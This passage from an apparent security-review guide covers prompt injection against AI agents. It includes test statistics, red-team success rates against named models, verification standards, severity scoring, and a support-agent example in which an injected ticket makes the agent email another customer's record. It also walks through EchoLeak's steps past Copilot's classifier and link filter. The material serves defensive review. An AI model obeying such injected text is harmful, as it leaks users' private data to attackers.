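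Replacing the model can change the result just as much. In a Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated attacker against successive versions of Gemini, with up to 150 queries on each of 100 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 83% of the scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash but only 21% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Testing on a cheaper stand-in model is also unreliable. Hofer and colleagues optimised one kind of attack on a small Qwen model, and it succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewer should therefore test the exact model the agent uses, record its version, and repeat the test when that model is replaced.

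### What a clean result means

Suppose the reviewer files 60 test tickets and the phone number never reaches the outside mailbox. If each attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

When none of n attempts succeeds, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For 60 attempts, that is 3/60, or about 5%. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives the exact formula and a two-sided version, which would put the bound for 60 attempts at 6.0%.

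The shop can't conclude that the true rate is zero, or even low enough to accept, since an attacker can keep filing tickets. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The 60 attempts must also be independent. If the reviewer wrote 12 injections and tried each one five times, the attempts with the same wording would tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the test amounts to only 12 attempts, and the upper bound rises to 22%.

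Sixty attempts may be too few to find a vulnerability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At a rate of 0.5%, 60 independent attempts would all fail about 74% of the time.

Clean results can still be good evidence about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, argues that a clean result is stronger evidence if the test would usually succeed against a weak system and seldom against a strong one. In Kaur's illustration, if a test breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, one failed attempt reduces the odds that a system is weak by a factor of nine. A test that breaks both kinds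 equally often gives no information when it fails. The reviewer can partly check whether the attacks would succeed against a weak system by trying them on a deliberately weakened copy of the support agent. If they fail there too, the 60 failures on the real agent are very little evidence that it is secure.

### Attackers who adapt

The bound covers only attacks like those the reviewer tried. An adaptive attacker studies how each attempt failed and changes the next one, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt and the formula no longer applies.

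Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on 1,024 browser tasks with seven models. Unchanged injections, mostly collected from live websites, succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of the tasks. Software then examined what the agent had done and revised each failed injection, for up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant of the seven, and to 95.41% for the least resistant. The shop's test is about the same size, but here each failure helped the attacker improve the next attempt.

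Against Sonnet 5, the revised attacks succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where the goal was to alter the agent's answer, but on only 7.90% of tasks where the goal was to change something in the system. Getting the support agent to write a false reply in a test is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could also obtain a refund.

A more capable attacker may find exploits that weaker ones miss even after many attempts. Kurakin and colleagues set teams of AI agents to search for injections and share notes on what worked. In their main comparison, with Gemini 4 Argon as the target, three weaker Gemini models broke none of the 100 scenarios in 150 queries each. (In a later run, one of the three broke about 1%.) The rule of three would put the upper bound near 3% of scenarios. But Argon itself, used as the attacker, broke 13% within 150 queries and 34% with the full budget of 320, so the weaker models'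 failures reflected their own limits as well as the target's strength. These figures don't carry over directly to finished products, because the researchers turned off Google's defences outside the model and used harmless actions as the attacker's goals.

An agent that handles more kinds of tasks also gives attackers more chances. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, about 5% of attack runs against GPT-5 succeeded, but over four separate searches for an injection, the best method succeeded at least once on 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attacker goal.

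Adaptive attacks don't always do much better than fixed ones. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that on Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model it tested, its adaptive attack succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios and a fixed text succeeded in 4. For that model, a test with fixed attacks would have been a fairly good guide to what this particular attacker could do.

A reviewer who uses an automated attacker should report which model the attacker used, how many queries it had, and how much of the agent's responses it could see. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) is a good example. Its hand-written attacks failed in all 20 attempts on each model, and its automated attacker had at most five queries for each combination of task and template. The paper does not conclude that automated attackers can't succeed, and it names a better-trained one that might.

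### Proven and unproven paths

A successful test proves that the path was open in the version tested. A failed test leaves the path in place, because the model might still follow an attack worded differently. Removing the path requires a design change, such as code that fixes the email's recipient and limits whose record the agent can look up. The report must therefore state whether each path is proven, tested without success or untested. For the shop, it might state that all 60 attempts, made with 12 wordings on a named model version, failed and that no code limits the path.

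The same rule applies after a repair. If the attack that showed the path was exploitable now fails, the developers may have blocked only its specific wording, as Brave found when it retested Comet. The reviewer should look for the new limit in the code and test it directly.

Some developers would rather see only proven paths. Trail of Bits contrasts the "real security risks" it demonstrated in Comet with "theoretical vulnerabilities". A scan can list many possible paths for a single agent, many of them harmless. If each is reported as a separate finding, developers will waste time on the harmless ones and may miss the few that matter. A working attack also shows a busy team exactly what could go wrong.

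The objection is right about the number of findings, but requiring proof that a path can be exploited would delay repairs until somebody found wording that made the attack work, which in Comet's case partly depended on a typing error. Proof also doesn't guarantee a quick response, as Adnan Khan found when he reported the weakness in Cline.

To keep unproven paths manageable, teams can group them by the repair that would close them. In the support agent, removing fetch_url closes five of the eight paths, so the developers need only one finding for those five. The team can then rank the groups, starting with paths that any stranger can use, that no code limits, and that end in serious or irreversible harm. Teams should spend testing time on paths where the result could change a decision. If the shop can remove fetch_url in an afternoon, it should do so without waiting for a test attack to succeed.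 If a repair would take months, a successful test may persuade the owner to pay for it, or to switch off the tool in the meantime.

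## Checking the design against published requirements

Path tracing and attack tests depend heavily on what the reviewer thinks to look for. A verification standard is a published list of requirements that auditors can check one by one, so they assess every design against the same criteria. Because the wording is fixed, a developer who disputes a result has to argue about the evidence. Most standards also have levels of assurance, so an online shop needn't meet every requirement that a power station must. A buyer can compare reviews of two suppliers' agents if both reviewers used the same version and level.

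### OWASP's verification standard

The most detailed standard for this purpose is the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which OWASP modelled on its older standard for ordinary applications, the ASVS. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, covering topics from training data to monitoring. Chapters 2 (input validation), 9 (orchestration and agents) and 10 (MCP) matter most for prompt injection.

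Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least this level. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The support agent reads customer records and pays refunds, so it belongs at Level 2.

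OWASP's *序文*, the preface in a partly translated Japanese copy of the pre-release text, explains that each requirement begins with "Verify that" and that an auditor must be able to confirm it objectively by testing, inspection or audit. Requirement 9.4.3 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can check this in a few minutes by comparing the schedule with a record of the last few changes. But an organization could define a schedule of once every five years and pass. Regular rotation also doesn't stop prompt injection, because an agent that follows injected instructions is using its own valid credentials.

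AISVS leaves out anything already in ASVS, such as session management. The repaired support agent depends on the customer's login to decide whose record it may open, so it could pass an audit against AISVS alone even if its login were broken. OWASP advises applying the two standards together.

Version numbers matter because the text has changed a lot. OWASP's (2026) abstract for a talk on 25 June 2026 still described more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. OWASP has now locked version 1.0 and is working on 1.01 separately. It recommends including the version in identifiers, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because C9.4.3 alone refers to whichever requirement has that number in the latest edition.

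A research wiki accompanies the standard and covers all 191 requirements. For each one, it lists the attacks the control defends against, audit steps with the evidence to collect, and known gaps. The gaps include ratings of how mature the available tools are, so an auditor should read them before passing any control that depends on a detector.

The security consultancy Blueinfy sends AISVS questionnaires to development teams before or while they build a system. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that this leads to fewer redesigns and less repair work, but it gives no figures, and Blueinfy sells such reviews. The timing still makes sense, because a question like "Can an AI agent invoke privileged tools without sufficient authorization?" is easier to act on before the agent is built.

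### Structure and filtering

Some requirements call for structure, meaning a limit that holds whatever the text says. Others call for filtering, meaning a check that tries to recognise bad text and lets the rest through. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, makes a similar distinction in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the Orchideas Framework*. It calls a system "secure by construction" if breaking a security property requires explicitly bypassing the structure. In a system that relies on added checks, a developer can break the property just by forgetting one, and the checks are never perfect.

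Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, written for the assurance firm LRQA, summarises the standard's agent and MCP chapters. Seven of the controls it lists affect what happens when untrusted content mixes with instructions. The table sorts these controls and gives evidence that should satisfy an auditor of the original support agent, assuming its five tools run on an MCP server.

| Control | Kind | Evidence |
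|---|---|---|
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Structure | A list of those actions, the code that holds each call, and a scripted refund that stays on hold until someone approves it |
| Tool isolation | Structure | Sandbox and network settings for each tool, a list of everything it can write to (including caches), and a failed attempt by fetch_url to open an internal page |
| Runtime authorisation | Structure | The policy, the code that applies it outside the model, and a logged refusal |
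| Tool-level authorisation | Structure | The scope of each tool's credential, and a refused call that exceeded it |
| Allow-listed MCP servers | Structure | The list, the name of its owner, and a failed attempt to connect an unlisted server |
| Schema validation | Filtering if any field accepts free text, otherwise structure | The schema with its free-text fields marked, and a malformed response that code rejected |
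| Screening of MCP tool responses for injections | Filtering | The point in the code that every response must pass, a planted injection that the detector caught, and its miss rate on recent attacks |

A single row may correspond to several numbered requirements, so the auditor should work from the released wording. For runtime authorisation, the auditor needs to see that the model's output can't change the policy, which a settings page alone doesn't show.

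Chapter 2 relies more on filtering, judging by a draft described in *The First Real Standard for AI Security*, an April 2026 blog post. Draft requirement 2.1.1 called for screening all external input. The auditor would compare the list of screened inputs with the map from the start of the review, since developers often forget error messages and file names. Draft requirement 2.2.1 called for Unicode normalisation, which converts variant forms of a character to a standard one, making it harder to disguise words from a filter. A test ticket written with variant characters, along with a log of what reached the model, would be enough evidence.

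Draft 2.1.2 called for an instruction hierarchy, which is a separation the model is asked to follow rather than one created by structure or filtering. Role labels in a logged context aren't enough evidence by themselves, so the auditor should also ask for the attack success rate of the exact model in use.

Five of the seven controls in the table are clearly structural. They limit which tools, servers and data the agent can use, or what it can do without a person's approval. The other two deal with the text itself, but they may only filter it. None of the seven requires the developer to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools, as the dual LLM pattern does. An agent can therefore meet all seven with tickets and instructions in the same context, relying on a detector to catch injections in the tickets.

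This balance probably exists because the requirements have to fit every AI system. A standard can't easily require a dual LLM design when many useful agents would stop working under it. The reviewer therefore has to determine whether this particular agent could do its job with the two kept apart.

### Other frameworks

The Cloud Security Alliance publishes audit steps for each control in its AI Controls Matrix, adapted to the company's role. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) is for companies that run platforms connecting models to other software. A company that builds its own agent would use *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026).

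In the platform version, control AIS-09 covers input validation. The auditor checks that the provider documents its procedures, has technical measures against adversarial input, regularly attacks its own system, acts on the results, monitors how well the measures work and keeps them up to date. These checks assess how well the provider manages its filters, so a provider could pass every check with a filter that misses a tenth of attacks.

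AIS-11 is more useful for tracing paths. Its wording is only "Establish security boundaries for agents", but its audit steps are specific. The auditor confirms that each agent has its own narrowly scoped tokens, that policies govern how agents call one another, and that rules restrict the messages and memory they share. These steps could catch an injection that travels from one agent to another in a summary. The auditor also simulates a misbehaving agent to check whether the provider can freeze it. Another control, AIS-04, requires threat modelling to cover "cross-service abuse paths", which is the closest requirement to the path tracing in an architectural review.

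The matrix also requires an assessment at least once a year by assessors who are independent of both the component suppliers and the provider's operations staff. This requirement is stricter than those of most internal reviews.

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, publishes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. The December 2025 version, reproduced in LatticeFlow AI's *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, links 46 risks to 108 controls. One control, CTRL-0015, treats both tool descriptions and tool outputs as untrusted input, which closes a gap in designs that assume descriptions are safe. But it relies mostly on filtering, calling for descriptions to be sanitised and scanned for embedded instructions.

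GovTech's control on human approval, CTRL-0006, lists financial transactions, data deletion, external communications and changes to system configuration as examples of high-impact actions. The approval screen should show what the agent will do, why it chose that action and the possible consequences. If the model writes the explanation, an injection could influence it, so the reviewer should check that code rather than the model fills in the rest of the screen. LatticeFlow AI's site is designed to link each control to pass-or-fail tests, but it has no tests yet for this framework, so two auditors could easily reach different results.

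The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is meant to raise awareness, and AISVS supplies the detailed controls. OWASP (2025) published the list in December 2025, after issuing a taxonomy of agent threats and a threat-modelling guide. Its first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, covers attackers who redirect an agent through prompt injection, deceptive tool outputs, forged messages from other agents or poisoned data. LatticeFlow AI adapts the list into controls for one kind of agent. Its first control for this entry is to treat all natural-language input as untrusted, including calendar entries and messages from other agents. The list works well for checking that a review hasn't skipped a whole type of attack, but it's too general to determine whether a design passes. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had also received the Agent Control Standard as a donation.

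In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public how to secure AI agents. It has since summarised the responses. The summary may show where experts agree, but it isn't a set of requirements that a design can be checked against. NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. In an August 2025 concept paper, it proposed one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents.

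None of these documents binds a private company by itself as of October 2026. AISVS, the agentic Top 10 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix are voluntary, and GovTech's framework is government guidance. NIST's overlays for agents are still drafts. They may eventually carry more weight than the others with US federal agencies, which already have to follow NIST's general catalogue. A contract can make a voluntary standard binding, and OWASP suggests citing AISVS requirements when buying AI products. The contract should name the version and level, because otherwise a supplier could claim to conform after meeting only the baseline.

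### A conforming agent with open paths

Suppose the shop keeps the original support agent, with only the small repairs that left it with eight paths, and adds all seven controls from the table instead of redesigning it. An attacker then files a ticket containing an injection that makes the agent look up another customer and email the record to the attacker's address. Each control works as intended:

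- The MCP server is on the approved list, because the shop runs it.
- The ticket passes schema validation, because the field for its text contains text.
- The detector screens the ticket and doesn't recognise the injection.
- The agent has permission to call lookup_customer, because it needs customer records for its job.
- It also has permission to call send_email, and the runtime policy allows messages to any valid address.
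- Each tool runs in its own sandbox, but the record passes from one to the other through the model's context.
- A person must approve refunds. The shop didn't classify emails as high-impact because the agent sends hundreds a day.

The theft takes two calls, and the shop authorised both. The seven controls check one call at a time, so none compares the person whose record the agent read with the person who receives the email. An auditor could collect good evidence for all seven controls without noticing that the theft is possible.

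The detector is then the only control that might stop this attack, and the attacker can keep filing tickets until one gets past it. The model might still ignore the injection, but if the model follows it, no code will stop the theft.

Requiring approval for refunds adds a human check to two of the eight paths and leaves six open. Under GovTech's definition, which includes external communications, the shop would also have to approve emails. That would cover four more paths, but it would mean hundreds of approvals a day, which encourages careless clicking. The last two paths send customer records out through fetch_url. A web request is arguably an external communication too, but few shops would make an employee approve each one.

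A safer design can also fail a requirement. If the shop used the redesigned agent, whose main model never receives the ticket, and did not screen tickets for injections, an auditor might mark the screening requirement as failed, although this agent is much safer than the one that passed. The auditor can record the failure along with the structural limit that makes up for it, and the shop may decide to add screening anyway, since it takes little work.

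Conformity is still useful because it shows that named controls existed and worked when the auditor checked them. Checking for it also catches ordinary omissions, such as a server that accepts expired tokens, that a reviewer focused on tracing injections might miss. The reviewer can connect this check to the rest of the review by adding a checklist column for the paths that each control closes. In the support agent's checklist, that column would be empty for all seven controls, with a note beside human approval that two paths now depend on an employee's judgement.

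## Writing up findings and rating their severity

A written finding should be clear enough that the person who has to close an open path can act without asking the reviewer what it means. That person often took no part in the review, and may be a new developer or a manager deciding whether to pay for the repair. Each finding covers one path, or a group of paths that a single repair would close.

### The parts of a finding

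| Part | What the reviewer writes |
|---|---|
| Title | Who can do what harm, in one sentence |
| Affected components | The tools, memory stores and servers on the path, with their versions and the model's |
| Path | Each step from source to sink, including any private data collected on the way |
| Attacker | Who can write to the source, what access they need, and what an employee has to do |
| Evidence | What the reviewer learned from the design, a scan or a test |
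| Effect | The worst completed result, in records, money or messages |
| Severity | The score, with every input |
| Structural remedy | A change that closes the path whatever the model outputs, and a way to test it |
| Interim measure | Something the team can do today |
| Residual risk | The harm still possible after the remedy |
| Owner | A named person and a date |
| Review triggers | Changes that would make the finding out of date |

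"Anyone who can file a ticket can have any customer's record emailed to them" is a better title for a finding than "Prompt injection in the support agent", which would fit every finding in the shop's report. The more specific title lets a manager see why the finding matters without reading further.

The evidence needs enough detail for someone else to check it. A design reading needs the file and line of code, a scan needs the scanner's name and version, and a test needs the number of attempts, wordings and successes. The reviewer also states in the finding whether the path is proven, tested without success or untested. If the path breaks a published requirement, the reviewer can cite the requirement with its version number.

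The structural remedy and the interim measure need separate entries because a team under pressure tends to implement only the quicker one. The interim measure should have an end date.

### What published reports leave out

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and email. The security firm Aim Labs discovered it, and Microsoft disclosed it in June 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes a path that an outsider could use without the victim clicking anything:

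1. The attacker sends the victim an email containing an injection, which gets past Microsoft's injection classifier.
2. Copilot reads the email along with the victim's private data.
3. Copilot's reply includes an image whose address contains some of that data. The address has a format that Copilot's link filter misses.
4. The victim's software loads the image automatically. It is allowed to contact the address because it belongs to Microsoft Teams, and the Microsoft service passes the request on to the attacker.

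The case study is a good model for the path section of a finding, because it names each defence the attack got past and explains how. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before Microsoft fixed it.

The official entry for EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known software flaws, is much less useful. The copy in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) describes the flaw in one sentence, which attributes the disclosure of information to "Ai command injection". It doesn't mention the email or the image, and it lists no affected version. The copy in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists no vendor fix, although Microsoft had already repaired the service on its own servers. A customer who read only these records could not tell whether they needed to do anything.

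Security firms usually describe the path well but can be vague about what they tested. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes how Zenity Labs attacked an agent much like the support agent. An injected email made the agent reply to the attacker with customer data from Salesforce, a sales database. Zenity had built the agent as a replica of one that the consultancy McKinsey made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The test proves that the design is exploitable as Zenity copied it, but McKinsey's own agent may have had further limits. Office 365 for IT Pros also says it instinctively distrusts researchers' reports because so many are overhyped. A reviewer will have readers like this too, and the best way to persuade them is to state exactly what was tested.

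Trail of Bits' account of the Comet audit omits the number of attempts and gives only general recommendations. A private finding needs to include the number of attempts and a fix for the specific attack path.

OWASP publishes a machine-readable format for assessments of agents. Each entry has a title, a description, a risk category and all the numbers behind its score. There is no separate field for the path, the evidence, the remedy or the owner, so a team that used only this format could know a finding's score without knowing who should fix it. The field for the system's version is optional.

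### CWE-1427, the weakness category

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of types of flaw, maintained by the non-profit MITRE. A CWE number identifies the kind of mistake behind a flaw, unlike a CVE number, which identifies one flaw in one product. Putting a CWE number on a finding lets a company count how often it makes the same mistake.

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, added in November 2024, covers software that builds prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. The entry says design review can be an effective way to find the weakness and works best alongside tests of the running system.

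CWE-1427 fits indirect injection less well than its name suggests. MITRE advises that a different CWE number may be needed when the root cause is trusting third-party content that the developer shouldn't have trusted. EchoLeak shows that classification practice is still unsettled. Microsoft first filed it under CWE-77, the broader command injection category that includes CWE-1427. According to OpenCVE, the entry moved to the even broader CWE-74 in February 2026.

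The choice of category can also influence the repair. CWE-1427's full title begins "Improper Neutralization of Input", and MITRE rates sanitising that input as highly effective. That rating holds for MITRE's first example, a program that expects two CWE numbers, because code can reject anything else, but a support ticket has no such format. MITRE's second example is a chatbot with a secret in its system prompt. MITRE suggests telling the model not to reveal the secret, which is only a requested separation, but adds that the design could keep secrets out of the prompt altogether.

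For the support agent, the reviewer could list CWE-1427 together with CWE-862, the category for missing authorisation. CWE-862 helps the developer trace the problem to lookup_customer, which never checks whose record the agent may read.

### CVSS and where it fits badly

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains it. The assessor answers fixed questions about how difficult the attack is and what it damages, and a calculator turns the answers into a score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical.

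EchoLeak has two scores under CVSS version 3.1, one from Microsoft and one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). GCVE reproduces both.

| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| How difficult is the attack? | Works over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction | Same |
| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
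| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Score | 9.3, Critical | 7.5, High |

Copilot's purpose is to draw on a user's mail and files, so it is hard to say where the flawed component ends, and neither answer is clearly wrong. Many companies set repair deadlines by severity band, so the two answers would have led to different deadlines for the same flaw.

Version 4.0 replaces the question about spread with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for the systems beyond it. The assessor still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends, but must now show what is on each side of that boundary. The table gives the scores for the support agent's path from read_ticket through lookup_customer to send_email, before any repair.

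| CVSS 4.0 metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Tickets arrive over the internet |
| Attack complexity | Low | No code stands in the attacker's way |
| Attack requirements | None | The attack needs no special conditions |
| Privileges required | None | Anyone can file a ticket |
| User interaction | Passive | An employee only has to handle the ticket as usual |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | The agent can read every customer's record |
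| Integrity and availability, vulnerable system | None | This path only discloses data |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability, other systems | None | The reviewer counts the customer database as part of the vulnerable system |

In the standard shorthand, this is AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, which scores 7.1. Setting user interaction to "none", as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, would raise the score to 8.7.

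None of the metrics measures how often an attack works. A "Low" complexity rating doesn't reflect the reviewer's 60 failed test tickets, while a "High" rating would move the score into the Medium band even though nothing in the code stops the attack. The finding should therefore report the test results beside the score.

The damage also depends on the connected tools. The same injection in an agent that can only read tickets would expose almost nothing. A supplier can't give its agent one lasting score, because it doesn't know which tools customers will connect. The reviewer can score a path only for a particular installation, and has to rescore it when the tools change.

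### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The latest version is 0.8, released on 19 March 2026 according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The calculation has two steps:

AARS = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + AARS) × M

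B is the CVSS score. AARS, the "Agentic AI Risk Score", is added to B and fills part of the gap between B and 10. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0.

T depends on how developed the attack is. It is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because injections are often plain language, so turning a demonstration into a real attack takes little work. M is 1.00 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. EchoLeak's published scores can't be used in the formula because they are CVSS 3.1 scores, which OWASP doesn't accept.

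The last two columns of the next table give the scores for the support agent's path before and after the repair. In the repaired version, code takes both the customer number and the recipient from the ticket author's login.

| Factor | Scores 0.0 | Scores 1.0 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is always involved | Acts alone in production | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Broad, powerful tools | 1.0 | 0.5 |
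| Language | Structured input only | Natural language drives tool calls | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Broad outside signals drive decisions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | High variance with weak limits | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Full record of every decision | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
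| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on different roles as it runs | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent interaction | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can alter its tools or run code it writes | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum (F) | | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The repair narrows what the two tools can do and limits the effect of unpredictable model output, so it lowers two of the factors. Before the repair, the calculation is:

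AARS = (10 − 7.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 1.83

AIVSS = (7.1 + 1.83) × 1.00 ≈ 8.9

The next table compares this with two possible responses. The first adds a detector that screens tickets for injections, and the second makes the repair.

| Input | No change | Detector only | Limits in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| F | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| T | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AARS | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.55 |
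| M | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| AIVSS | 8.9, High | 7.4, High | 5.8, Medium |

The final score misleadingly suggests that a medium-severity problem remains, even though other customers' records can no longer leave by this path. M never falls below 0.67, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.1 can't score less than 4.8. OWASP set this floor, which it calls provisional, because agents can behave in ways that tests don't anticipate. That unpredictability is a good reason to be cautious about a detector, but the limits in code hold however the model behaves.

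Recalculating the CVSS score after the repair doesn't solve the problem. With no damage left to rate, B would be 0, but the formula would still give 3.6 because it adds more as B falls. The reviewer should mark the path as closed once a test confirms the limits, and keep the numbers only as a record of the calculation.

OWASP cautions that its scores are ordinal: they put findings in order but don't measure the distance between them. It tells assessors not to average scores or rank findings within the same band, though it still treats the difference between bands as meaningful. The same caution should apply to the formula's inputs, because adding ten factors assumes that half a point for memory matters as much as half a point for self-modification, and OWASP offers no evidence for this. A score close to a boundary also shouldn't decide a deadline by itself. If a second reviewer thought the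 support agent's logs were poor and gave opacity 1.0, the score would rise from 8.9 to 9.1 and the finding would become Critical.

The system's adjusted scores also cluster near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores that range from Low to Critical, but after the adjustment, seven are Critical and three are High. One of the High examples, an assistant with no external tools that an attacker gradually steers into giving inaccurate answers, rises from 2.1 to 7.1. OWASP interprets a rise this large as a sign that the team should restrict the agent instead of patching the original flaw.

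Most AIVSS factors are the same for every finding in one agent, so AIVSS ranks those findings in much the same order as CVSS does. AIVSS is more useful for comparing the same flaw in two agents. OWASP is also drafting a companion method called SSVC, a decision tree whose questions help a team turn a severity band into a decision about repairs. For EchoLeak, the US cybersecurity agency CISA answered that nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw and that attackers could automate exploitation. It rated the technical impact "partial" on 11 June 2025 and "total" three days later, so SSVC also depends on judgement.

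### The support agent's finding

Here is the finished finding for the unrepaired agent.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Anyone who can file a ticket can have any customer's record emailed to them |
| Affected components | read_ticket, lookup_customer and send_email in the current live release, with the model version named in the test log |
| Path | The attacker's ticket enters the context through read_ticket. The model calls lookup_customer with another customer's number, then calls send_email with the record and the attacker's address. |
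| Attacker | Any member of the public, without an account. An employee must ask the agent to handle the ticket, which is normal work. |
| Evidence | Design reading: lookup_customer accepts any customer number, send_email accepts any address, and no code compares the two. Test: 60 tickets with 12 wordings all failed. Status: tested without success, path open. |
| Effect | Disclosure of one record per lookup. The agent can repeat the calls, so the whole customer table is at risk. |
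| Severity | CVSS 4.0: 7.1, High. AIVSS 0.8: 8.9, High. Weaknesses: CWE-1427 and CWE-862. |
| Structural remedy | Require ticket authors to log in. Code takes the customer number and the recipient from that login and ignores any the model supplies. To test this, replace the model with a script that requests another customer's record and a different recipient. Neither value may take effect. |
| Interim measure | Remove lookup_customer from the agent today. Employees look up records themselves until the repair is live. |
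| Residual risk | Someone who takes over a customer's account can obtain that customer's record. Separate findings cover refunds, messages in the shop's name and fetch_url. |
| Owner | The head of customer support owns the risk. The lead developer makes the repair within 30 days. Both entries carry a person's name. |
| Review triggers | Any change to these three tools, the login, the database permissions or the model, and any new tool |

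Removing lookup_customer is a better interim measure than turning off send_email because it keeps customer records out of the agent's context. If send_email were turned off but the agent still drafted replies for employees to send, it could put another customer's record in a draft addressed to the attacker, and a busy employee might not notice.

The severity entry is High even though every test attack failed, and the shop's developers will probably object. The reason is in the evidence entry. The model resisted the 12 wordings tested, but nothing else in the system would stop an attack if a different wording got past the model.

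### Changes that call for a new review

OWASP recommends a new assessment after any material change to the system's architecture or significant change in known attacks, and at scheduled intervals. The reviewer can specify what to check after each kind of change so that the client doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, agent or memory store | The map, and every path that combines the addition with what was already there |
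| A new model, or new weights for the same model | The attack tests, each repeated several times |
| A wider permission, such as a higher refund limit | The effect and severity of each path that uses it |
| A changed server or tool description | The code and description, against the version the reviewer read |
| A newly published attack technique | Open paths, and risks that someone has accepted |

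MITRE advises retesting whenever the model's weights change. This can be difficult if another company hosts the model, because that company may update it under the same name. The client should ask for a fixed version or advance notice of changes. Where code enforces the limit, rerunning the scripted test is usually enough.

### What counts as a vulnerability

Vendors and researchers disagree about whether an injection is a vulnerability if nobody has used it to cross a security boundary, for example by reaching another person's data. In August 2023, Microsoft (2023) extended its severity classification to AI systems so that its engineers and outside researchers could discuss reports on the same terms. One category, inference manipulation, covers attacks that change a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit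 when it rates a report.

The researcher John Russell sent Microsoft four reports about Copilot, including one injection that revealed its system prompt and another that ran commands inside its sandbox. According to the blog HackingPassion, Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". According to another blog, TecnetOne, Microsoft reasoned that the behaviour affected only the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. Both accounts are second-hand.

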